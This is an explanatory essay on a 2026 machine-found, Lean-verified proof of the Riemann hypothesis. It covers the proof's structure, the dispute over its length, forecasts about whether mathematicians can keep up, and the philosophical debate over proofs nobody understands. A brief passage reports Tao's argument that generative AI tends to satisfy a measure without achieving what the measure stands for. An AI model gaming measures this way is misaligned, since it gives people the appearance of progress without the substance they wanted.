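The total is 9.114. The smooth formula y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577, predicts 9.092, so the gap is about 0.02. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap always stays within roughly 0.046 × √y, which is 0.15 here.

The zeros of the zeta function account for this gap. Each zero adds a wave that swings above and below the prediction, and the wave's height grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. A zero with real part ½ gives a wave that grows like √y. A zero with real part 0.6 would give one that grows like y^0.6, which would eventually be far too tall. Since every wave swings both ways, it is enough to prove a one-sided bound, that is, to show that the sum never rises too far above the prediction.

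**The one-sided bound.** For any small number ε, the proof shows that the gap is at most y^(½ + 9ε), which is y^0.59 when ε = 0.01. The proof establishes this bound only for a combination of sums like the one above, taken with positive weights, and only for y within certain ranges. Each range runs from some number Y to Y^1.5, for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and such ranges exist for arbitrarily large Y.

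Establishing this ceiling is the hard part, and the long chains of theta lifts are used to do it. The proof also uses Galois representations, which express the symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations as matrices, and results from Iwasawa theory that limit the size of certain groups built from those symmetries. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

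Human accounts of the proof have so far been least detailed at this point. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, deduces the hypothesis from the ceiling. It reduces the ceiling to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a shorter deduction that needs such a bound only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), but it does not derive the arithmetic estimate behind the bound either.

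**From the bound to a zero-free half-plane.** The waves from infinitely many zeros overlap, so nobody can just look for one that is too tall. The Mellin transform separates them by multiplying the gap by y^(−s−1) and integrating over all y from 1 upwards, which gives a function of the complex number s. A wave y^ρ, coming from a zero at ρ, becomes 1/(s − ρ). This has a pole at ρ, meaning it grows without limit as s approaches ρ.

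If some zero had real part 0.6, its wave would rise above the ceiling of y^0.59, and its pole would contradict that ceiling. The proof controls the gap only within the chosen ranges, so it takes high derivatives of the transform, which depend mainly on values of y in one range. Because the weights are positive, the zero's contributions to the different sums cannot cancel. The same argument works with a smaller ε for a zero closer to the critical line. So the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than ½.

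**Reflection onto the critical line.** Riemann knew an equation that connects ζ(s) with ζ(1 − s), and it implies that every non-trivial zero at s has a partner at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would therefore have a partner with real part 0.6, but the previous step ruled that out. All the non-trivial zeros must therefore lie on the critical line.

Many number theorists can follow the analysis in the last two steps, and the readers' guide checks those steps separately in Lean, with the ceiling as an assumption. Nearly everything new and hard to understand was in the ceiling.

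### The length of the prose draft

In the note, Alpöge wrote that he had amused himself by producing a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he called unfit to post. Many people took the number at face value. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said the length surprised him more than the claim of a proof.

Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said on X the following Monday that the 250,000-page figure was a "joke". He had decided that he could not produce anything readable anyway, so he had gone for length, and he added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) that Alpöge had expected mathematicians to see the humour, and that he apologized.

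Even 60,000 pages would be four times the length of the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the page count is probably a poor measure of the argument. At the number of lines per page in the two formalizations of group theory, 17 million lines would correspond to between 6,000 and 18,000 ordinary pages, some of them covering known theorems that a paper would cite instead of proving. Alpöge predicted that others would shorten the proof drastically, and a Lean version of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November.

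### In what sense the proof was accessible only through machines

On the day the proof was released, nobody had read its 17 million lines, and Alpöge did not suggest that he had.

People may be able to check the proof by hand. At 20 seconds a line, one person would need about 48 working years to read the archive, so a team could in principle get through it, although some lines call tactics that may hide long calculations.

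The hypothesis was also an unexplained theorem, at least for the time being. Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Mathematicians had the plan of the proof, which they lack for the numbers that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits, but they could not say why the ceiling holds. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had digested them. He put this one last, behind a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow and a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

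No human proof was available as an alternative. On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis for years without AI. If correct, it would have provided a second proof, one that people could read. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the draft, and by Masullo's own account it was far from ready.

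## Two forecasts about whether people will keep up

Nobody could explain the Riemann proof when it came out. Some mathematicians expect that most important new results will soon be like this and that people will fall further behind every year. Others expect people to understand the results after a delay, as they have with many difficult human proofs.

### The case that people will be left behind

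Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist at the University of Cambridge, made an early forecast in his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*. In a section titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?", he described how computers might gradually take over the proving of theorems. Mathematicians would end up learning to operate these machines and finding uses for them. This would be a valuable skill, he wrote, but "would hardly be pure mathematics as we know it today". He thought this change was decades away, and perhaps a century.

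His examples came from combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, where many problems are easy to state and proofs need few abstract concepts. In 2000 a sceptic could fairly object that computers would do much worse in fields like number theory, where students need years to learn the definitions. That objection is weaker now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis using automorphic forms and Galois representations.

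Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University, who credits his computer as a collaborator, argues that mathematics has stayed shallow because people have to understand it. *Mathematics, Computers and Zeilberger* (2008), a blog post, reproduces his comparison of mathematics to climbing a mountain. People climb in "tiny steps, each comprehensible to a human", while a computer can take much longer steps and reach summits that no person will. In *Opinion 189* (2024), Zeilberger credits the logician Kurt Gödel with showing that most short statements have very long proofs, and concludes that anything a person can prove in full is trivial.

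The comparison suits a SAT solver, which can treat "no colouring of the numbers up to 161 exists" as one fact although the proof has 11 trillion clauses. It suits Lean less well, because formal proofs usually take smaller steps than human authors do. A reader gets lost in 17 million lines because there are too many steps, even if each one is easy.

Zeilberger (2007) does not regret any of this. In *Opinion 84*, he proposes that mathematicians stop trying to follow every line and settle for "meta-understanding", which means understanding the algorithm that produced a proof. He points out that no mathematician asks to see the details when a computer finds that some 200-digit number is not prime. But this works best when people know how the algorithm reaches its answers. Anyone can learn exactly how a SAT solver works, whereas nobody can explain as precisely how Claude came to propose long chains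 of theta lifts. For the Riemann proof, the closest substitute is to understand Lean's kernel, which gives people a reason to believe the theorem but doesn't explain why it is true.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined where this might lead in a one-page story in *Nature*, written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered before birth, now do the research and share it through a neural link that ordinary people cannot use. Even brilliant people find translations of their findings puzzling. The remaining human scientists interpret metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart and monitor metahuman laboratories from a distance. They have had some success, and experiments have confirmed one team's interpretation of ten-year-old papers.

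People in Chiang's story stay behind because no therapy can convert a brain that has already started to develop. The barrier to machine-written mathematics is less absolute, because it arrives as code or prose that people can read. The more relevant detail is that the story's scientists come to understand results from old papers while the metahumans move on.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received a Fields Medal in July 2026. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, report that he ended his prize lecture by predicting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expects it to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. "I believe that some version of maths as it exists today will be lost", he said, adding that people could grieve for it. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026)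 reports that he thinks AI will be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics "within two years".

Tsimerman was about to join OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. When the reporter suggested that AI might be poor at building new theories, he was sceptical. He answered that people had once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would manage contest problems but never research.

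Gowers in 2000 and Tsimerman in 2026 forecast that machines would overtake people at *doing* mathematics. This would not by itself put the results out of reach, since people can often follow a proof they could never have found. But they need training to follow it, and Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that the careers they would prepare for may not exist. In a 2026 blog post that Understanding AI quotes, Gowers warned that the literature might grow enormously with "no corresponding community of human experts" who understand it. This is the most convincing version of the forecast, because it could come true even if every machine proof were readable.

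### The argument and its weakest premise

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but together they suggest something like this:

1. Machines find proofs much faster than people do.
2. Proofs keep getting cheaper, so the number of new results keeps growing.
3. A person has a limited memory and perhaps 45 working years.
4. Better explanations will not shorten the new results enough to make up the difference.

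If all four are true, people will understand a shrinking share of what is known.

The premise about speed became hard to deny in 2026. One person would need a whole career to read Alpöge's archive, but his timeline for the proof covers about six weeks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the archive probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

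The number of results is growing too. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an AI disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September, hundreds of further solutions in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, so they took very little human labour. Even if proofs stopped getting easier to produce, the argument would still work as long as machines stayed well ahead of people.

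Memory and working life limit what one mathematician can learn, but a group can divide the work. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Each specialist learned a part and relied on colleagues for the rest.

The weakest premise is that explanations cannot shorten the results enough. In 1321 Levi ben Gerson, a rabbi who wrote a textbook on arithmetic, needed a page and a half to prove that (a − b)c + a(b − c) = b(a − c). He used letters for numbers but reasoned mostly in words. With modern algebra the proof takes one line:

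(a − b)c + a(b − c) = ac − bc + ab − ac = ab − bc = b(a − c)

Readers' memories have not improved since 1321, but later mathematicians invented a notation in which the two copies of ac visibly cancel, and it also shortened thousands of other arguments. To show that people must fall behind, someone would have to argue that inventions like this will be too rare or come too late. That may be true for some theorems, since there are limits on how far anyone can shorten a proof, but nobody has shown it for most theorems people care about.

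### The case that understanding will follow

Frank Calegari, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, compares Alpöge's proof to a book taken off a library shelf. "Now that we have the book, we can all try to read it", he writes, and he ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin." The number theorist Brian Conrad had told The New York Times that it was outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari replies that a proof once could not exist unless its author understood it, but now it can. He sees no reason to throw the proof away while people try to understand it.

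Calegari borrows the library from a blog post by Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. As Understanding AI describes it, Litt imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find an answer for a visitor and explain it. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would work until they understood the answers. The guides matter a great deal to this forecast, and Alpöge's archive, whose code has no comments, is closer to a library without guides or a catalogue.

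Mathematicians want to understand the proof. According to Plus's *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne. The turnout is good evidence of interest, though it is weak evidence of how much anyone can yet explain.

Fortune (2026) reports that for Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", and the test is whether a person who knows the idea could reproduce the result from it alone. Understanding the proof by this standard doesn't require reading all 17 million lines, but it does require an idea from which a specialist could rebuild the argument. Buzzard doesn't think anyone has found one. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him saying a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even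 know why the theorem is true". Buzzard's comment leaves open that this could change but doesn't predict that it will.

The general argument for optimism is that first proofs are usually ugly and later ones are better. Whoever finds a proof uses whatever works and leaves the detours in. Others then know that the theorem is true and have one way to prove it, so they can remove the detours and choose definitions that make the hard step look natural. Terence Tao considers this the most valuable stage of mathematics. Alpöge seems to expect something similar, since McBurnett reports him saying that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

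Even Zeilberger agrees in part, predicting in *Opinion 100* (2009) that computers will find "much better, more elegant, nicely streamlined" proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and many other results. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, speculates that automation may drastically change the concepts mathematicians use. New concepts could shorten proofs, as algebra shortened Levi ben Gerson's, but people would first have to learn them, and concepts that suit a machine may not suit a person.

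It also helps that following a proof can be far easier than finding it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, gives the example of the computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, which is only half a page long but uses substitutions so strange that nobody had found them in 60 years.

There are two problems with relying on the past. First, the examples are a biased sample, because people remember theorems whose proofs became simple and forget those whose proofs stayed long, along with conjectures nobody proved. Second, machines are now solving problems that people failed to solve for decades, and these may be the ones without an easy proof. The proof of the four-colour theorem still needs a computer after 50 years of simplification.

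Second, the ugly first proofs of the past usually had an author who understood them and could answer questions, but Alpöge has not mastered large parts of his. Later mathematicians will have to recover the ideas from the code, or ask an AI system to explain them, before they can improve on them.

Some mathematicians are more optimistic still and expect to stay ahead of machines. Understanding AI reports that Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also won a Fields Medal in 2026, told a press conference that people would supply theories and ideas, AI would handle technical details, and mathematicians would keep revising what counts as a detail. In a 2014 book, Jordan Ellenberg described mathematicians keeping just ahead of computers "like action heroes outracing a fireball", though he made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers. The Riemann proof makes Deng's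 division of labour harder to defend, because Claude suggested the long chains of theta lifts, which were an idea rather than a detail.

People could also understand every theorem eventually and still fall behind. If machines prove ten major theorems a year and people absorb four, in the order they were proved, 30 theorems will be waiting after five years, and the newest will wait another seven and a half years. After ten years, 60 will be waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 years. Mathematicians could shorten the wait for the most important theorems by taking them first, and AI systems that explain well could help people absorb more than four a year. But Calegari also writes that if AI progresses next year as it did last year, many results as significant as the Riemann hypothesis are on the horizon, which would raise the number of major theorems machines prove each year.

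### How the forecasts have done so far

Most of the dated forecasts come from people who expect machines to overtake mathematicians.

| Forecast | Made | Due | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers: mathematicians mainly operate theorem-proving machines | 2000 | By about 2099 | Partly true of the Riemann proof, but Alpöge chose the problem and the overall plan |
| Zeilberger: people design algorithms for a century, then become spectators | 2007 | About 2107 | Language models already find proofs that no person designed an algorithm for |
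| Zeilberger: computers completely surpass people at mathematics | 2009 | About 2209 | Ahead on several famous problems |
| Zeilberger: present worries about checking proofs look laughable | 2024 | About 2124 | Checking matters more than before |
| Tsimerman: AI is better than mathematicians at mathematics | July 2026 | July 2028 | Ahead at some kinds of proof; definitions and choice of problems remain open |

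In an undated lecture, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers called progress in the field "disappointing" because the best programs could not solve many problems that were easy for a fairly good undergraduate. If anything, progress now looks faster than he forecast in 2000.

Zeilberger's predicted dates vary so much that they are hard to score. In *Opinion 196*, Zeilberger (2026) no longer gives dates in centuries and expects that "very soon" people will do mathematics only for fun, apart from about fifty professionals who compete like chess grandmasters. He has been right about the direction of change but has repeatedly revised his estimate of its speed. He also hoped that computers would not prove statements merely because people find them interesting, and would drop the demand for complete certainty. So far the opposite has happened, as when Claude's agents produced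 13 million lines of fully rigorous proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months after he wrote this.

Shorter-range judgments did badly in the summer of 2026. In July, Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible text. Lean rejects such filler, which helps explain how agents got past the problem so quickly. In August, Scientific American reported that nobody was any closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Tao's judgment was more accurate. In a public lecture in Philadelphia in July, he said that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major theorem that machines had proved and verified and that no person could explain, which happened in November.

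Yates thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken them. For Tsimerman's forecast to come true in full, AI would also have to be better than people at proposing conjectures and definitions, and the Riemann proof is weak evidence that it is.

The optimists have given no dates, so their forecast is harder to test. Evidence from the first two weeks mildly favours them. Besides the 76,000-line version, another team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, and McBurnett lists a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust. These are the early stages of understanding, and nobody yet knows how long the later ones will take.

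### What would tell the forecasts apart

Both sides expect AI to go on solving famous problems, so the number of solved problems will settle little.

The delay before people understand each result is a more useful measure. One could measure it from when a proof appears to when a specialist who took no part in finding it can explain the main idea without consulting the code. For the Riemann hypothesis, the delay began on 20 November 2026, and the idea to explain is the ceiling on the weighted sum over primes. A single delay will prove nothing, but people are keeping up if the delays for the next ten or so major theorems stay steady or shrink, and falling behind, though still learning, if each is longer than the last.

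The length of the best available proof is also a useful measure, provided that people compare versions written for readers. It would support the optimists if accounts of the Riemann proof shrank until a seminar could work through one in a year, including the ceiling, and Zeilberger if readers always had to take some steps on trust.

Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom extended his method to families of larger number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. Such an extension used to be good evidence that somebody understood the method, but it is weaker evidence now that agents can do so much of the work. Buzzard's standard is stricter, because it requires a person to rebuild the argument from the idea.

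Gowers's recent warning depends most on the number of new students, whose effect will take the longest to appear. The people now trying to read the Riemann proof learned number theory before any machine could have written such a proof. If few students follow them, the delays could stay short for years and then lengthen as these readers retire.

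## The view that a proof nobody understands is unfinished

Some mathematicians and philosophers hold that a proof is unfinished until somebody understands it, even if Lean has accepted every line. They may mean that people do not yet know the theorem, or that people know it but the knowledge is worth little so far. If Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood, mathematicians who held the second view could cite the hypothesis as a theorem, while those who held the first should go on writing "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" in their papers.

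### Tymoczko's argument about the four-colour theorem

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Proofs convince people, people can survey them, and somebody could in principle formalize them.
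2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's calculations by hand would take more than a lifetime.
3. People therefore rely on the computer, and their confidence in it depends on facts about the physical world, like a scientist's confidence in a laboratory instrument.
4. So people know the theorem partly through an experiment.

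Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone and a posteriori if it also rests on observation. People know a priori that two odd numbers add up to an even number, and a posteriori that copper conducts electricity. Tymoczko held that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical statement that people knew a posteriori. He argued that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had not proved it if every proof has to be surveyable, and that counting their work as a proof changed the concept of proof and made mathematics partly empirical. He accepted this change and concluded that mathematicians could no longer claim more certainty than natural scientists can.

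The word "survey" causes trouble from the start. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses it for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They suggest a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A proof can have either property without the other:

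| Proof | Can people check every step by hand? | Can people see why the steps are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Even × any whole number is even | Yes | Yes |
| Four-colour theorem | No | Yes |
| Schur's problem with five colours | No | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, as released | Perhaps, with a large team and many years | Only from the ceiling onwards |

Tymoczko's argument mostly concerns local surveyability, and by that test the Riemann proof may do better than the four-colour proof. The Riemann proof troubles mathematicians because nobody has a global view of it, as Appel and Haken had of theirs.

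Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. People who cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated proof do not conclude that it is a proof in some new sense, and Teller saw no reason to conclude this about a computer's proof, even if no mathematician can follow it. On his view, worries about hidden mistakes are only worries about whether the proof is correct. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but it does not answer the third step, because people still need a machine to find out that the proof is correct. The comparison is also imperfect, because the good mathematician can follow the proof, whereas Alpöge cannot yet follow all of his own proof.

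Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, argued that none of this was new. Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 2,915 on paper accepts the answer only because they believe that they copied the digits correctly and made no slip. These beliefs are empirical too, because they are about marks on paper. On this view, much of traditional mathematics was already partly empirical, and the computer only made that harder to ignore. Appel said that at an early public talk on the proof, people over forty could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

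The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a theorem known a posteriori is less certain. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know computer-proved theorems only a posteriori, but noted that a computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel (1984) pointed out that any reader who doubted his work could write a new program, enter the same inputs and rerun the calculation.

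Tymoczko's argument gives little support to the claim that nobody knows the Riemann hypothesis. Even if every step is right, it shows only that people know some theorems the way they know that copper conducts electricity, which everyone counts as knowledge.

### Wittgenstein and the reproducible proof

Stuart Shanker (1987) took the option Tymoczko had rejected, denying that Appel and Haken had proved anything. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that "Only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'". Wittgenstein thought people must be able to decide with certainty whether two proofs are the same. Copies may differ in handwriting or colour, but must reproduce whatever is essential. Shanker argued that Appel and Haken had only described an experimental procedure, and so had an empirical solution to the four-colour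 problem, not a theorem.

Secco and Pereira use Wittgenstein to reach the opposite conclusion. They think only the rule for a calculation has to be surveyable, not the process of carrying it out. Appel and Haken described the operations their programs performed, and anyone could follow the same instructions by hand, although nobody would live long enough to finish. A computer that follows them is calculating, and Wittgenstein insisted that calculation is not an experiment.

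This defence works for the four-colour theorem and for SAT solvers, but with the Riemann proof it has the same problem as Zeilberger's "meta-understanding", because nobody can state the rules by which Claude arrived at its ideas. The archive meets only part of Wittgenstein's standard, since people can copy it perfectly but can't pick out what is essential in it.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

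The topologist and Fields Medalist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about the subject, not when they fill a quota of definitions, theorems and proofs. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

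Thurston's evidence came partly from his own career. In the 1970s he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and he proved important theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was finishing it off, though he believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. Correct proofs, by a person who understood all of them, had driven people out of the field. This is only one case, but it is an example of what many mathematicians now fear from AI.

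Thurston behaved differently in his later work on three-dimensional spaces, when he put much of his effort into teaching other people his way of thinking. That also had a drawback. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recall in *After Math* that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used this work in 1993 as an example of a major insight whose proofs were too incomplete. Jaffe and Quinn warned that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", and Thurston wrote his essay in reply. Understanding without a full proof can hold up a field, so Thurston's example does not show that rigour is optional.

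Philosophers have been slow to follow him. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, writes that the philosophy of mathematics has traditionally asked what justifies claims to knowledge, although people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. That helps explain why the debate about the four-colour theorem so quickly became about whether people knew the theorem to be true.

### Tao's five stages

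In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) turns Thurston's view into a practical standard. He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics, citing the First Proof tests as evidence, and then to say what they want from it. He starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a problem with it.

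Pursued alone, that goal produces a flood of wrong solutions. Any mathematician with a public email address already receives false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So somebody has to verify the proofs. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI system, so somebody has to explain it. Other mathematicians must then accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the result should reach textbooks, with what Tao calls its right proof in place of its first. He calls this last step canonicalization. The Riemann proof had got about this far by early December 2026:

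| Stage | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Done on 16 November |
| Verifying it | Done by 21 November |
| Explaining it | Done for the last two steps, but not for the ceiling |
| Acceptance and use by other mathematicians | Begun, with one extension to larger number systems |
| Canonicalization | Not begun |

Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. He told an audience in Philadelphia that engineers and physicists want textbooks and will not dig through the latest research papers (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). AI systems also depend on this stage, because they learned mathematics from theories that people had already put in order.

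Tao also thinks that a proof can be explained too much. When an author has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and a reader learns where to slow down. AI-written prose can make routine and hard steps look equally easy. Tao shows a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

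The five stages rest on a more general argument. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to build theories, train students, sustain a community and make beautiful things. These goals used to advance together, because someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. So mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Tao expects AI to turn the number of solved problems into such a target, for two reasons. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding ways to satisfy a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. AI companies also earn money and attention from achievements that are easy to quote, such as solving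 a famous problem.

If he is right, proofs will go from scarce to abundant. Journals, prizes and hiring committees all developed when proofs were scarce. Unverified proofs will pile up first, then verified proofs without readable accounts, then readable papers without referees, and finally published results that nobody has worked into a theory. Some of this had begun before the summer of 2026. The database of problems posed by Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check them, and some of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

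Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". The rule still allows computer-assisted proofs. Appel and Haken could have given such a talk, and so could Thomas Hales on the Kepler conjecture, although no person could check either proof by hand. Alpöge, by his own account, could not yet give one on the technical core of the Riemann proof.

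When Tao calls a proof that nobody understands "incomplete", he means that work remains to be done on it. He is not claiming that the theorem is still in doubt, since he says that formal verification makes a proof's correctness independent of its author's reputation or diligence. If the rule banned releasing such proofs, it would defeat its purpose, because other people could not explain proofs they had never seen. It makes more sense as a rule for journals and for credit, and Tao does want the profession to give less prestige to whoever solves a problem first and more to exposition and refereeing.

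### A reason that one person can give another

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede come closer to saying that something is missing from the knowledge itself. In *After Math* they distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. A logical proof is valid step by step, and a machine can check it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use again. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some idea of why the theorem was true. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think a genuine proof has to be both.

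They wrote this after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They compare the answer, "yes", with the "42" that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. They admit the comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof and a manuscript. But they point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for this problem, wants a proof to provide "not only certitude, but also understanding".

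De Toffoli and Duede grant, however, that a Lean proof secures certainty, which is hard to combine with the claim that nobody knows the theorem. In their later article on the Riemann proof, they make the subtler argument that proofs matter because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. A reader can in principle check a proof alone. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the archive seems to be in a different position, since they can give a colleague no other reason to believe it.

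The colleague does not have to take even that on trust, because anyone with enough computing power can run Lean on the archive. They would then depend on software and hardware, which brings back Tymoczko's third step and the replies to it. (The philosopher Tyler Burge went further and argued that people can have a priori knowledge through a computer's proof.)

The phrase "in principle" is also ambiguous. If it allows a reader 48 working years, one person might be able to check the Riemann archive. If it allows only what a specialist could realistically do, one person could not check the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups either. So whether one person could check a proof does not separate the Riemann proof from human proofs that mathematicians accept. They differ more clearly in what a reader would learn. Someone who read the whole archive might confirm every step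 and still have nothing to tell a colleague except that each step was correct, whereas specialists who worked through the classification learned methods they could teach.

That is a strong objection to leaving the Riemann proof as it is. But it concerns what people can do with their knowledge, and someone can accept all of it while agreeing that people know the hypothesis is true.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further, arguing in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof can have epistemic value (value for knowing or understanding) even if nobody could formalize it, and that a formalizable proof may lack it. This makes sense of Thurston's case, in which people learned a great deal from arguments with gaps. A Lean proof can still give people knowledge, since a proof that adds little understanding can settle whether a statement is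 true.

Understanding a proof once helped establish that its result was true. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians judge an argument before they check it. An argument smells better if it has a clear strategy, with the hard part isolated and dealt with. A single wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but readers who understand the strategy can often repair it. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to distrust a proof that nobody understood. A formal proof that the kernel has accepted has no wrong signs to repair, so this reason mostly no longer applies to the proof itself, though it still applies to the definitions in the final statement.

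### The Fields Medalists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists, including Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, James Maynard and Terence Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

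The signatories do not dispute that AI systems solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to always mean finding new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years on talks, discussions and simplifications until students could learn the result from a textbook. The signatories fear that the rapid mass production of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They say an AI system's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and pass them on.

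These are claims about value, as the signatories openly say. The evidence is mixed. Thurston's experience with foliations supports the worry about fertile ground, but the crowd at Jack Thorne's Cambridge lecture suggests that at least one machine-found answer has attracted mathematicians. That interest may fade if such answers arrive every month.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, which gives people outside mathematics a reason to care whether mathematicians understand their results. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot simply send in questions and collect answers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, similarly calls the expert knowledge of mathematicians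 essential both for using mathematics and for finding new research questions.

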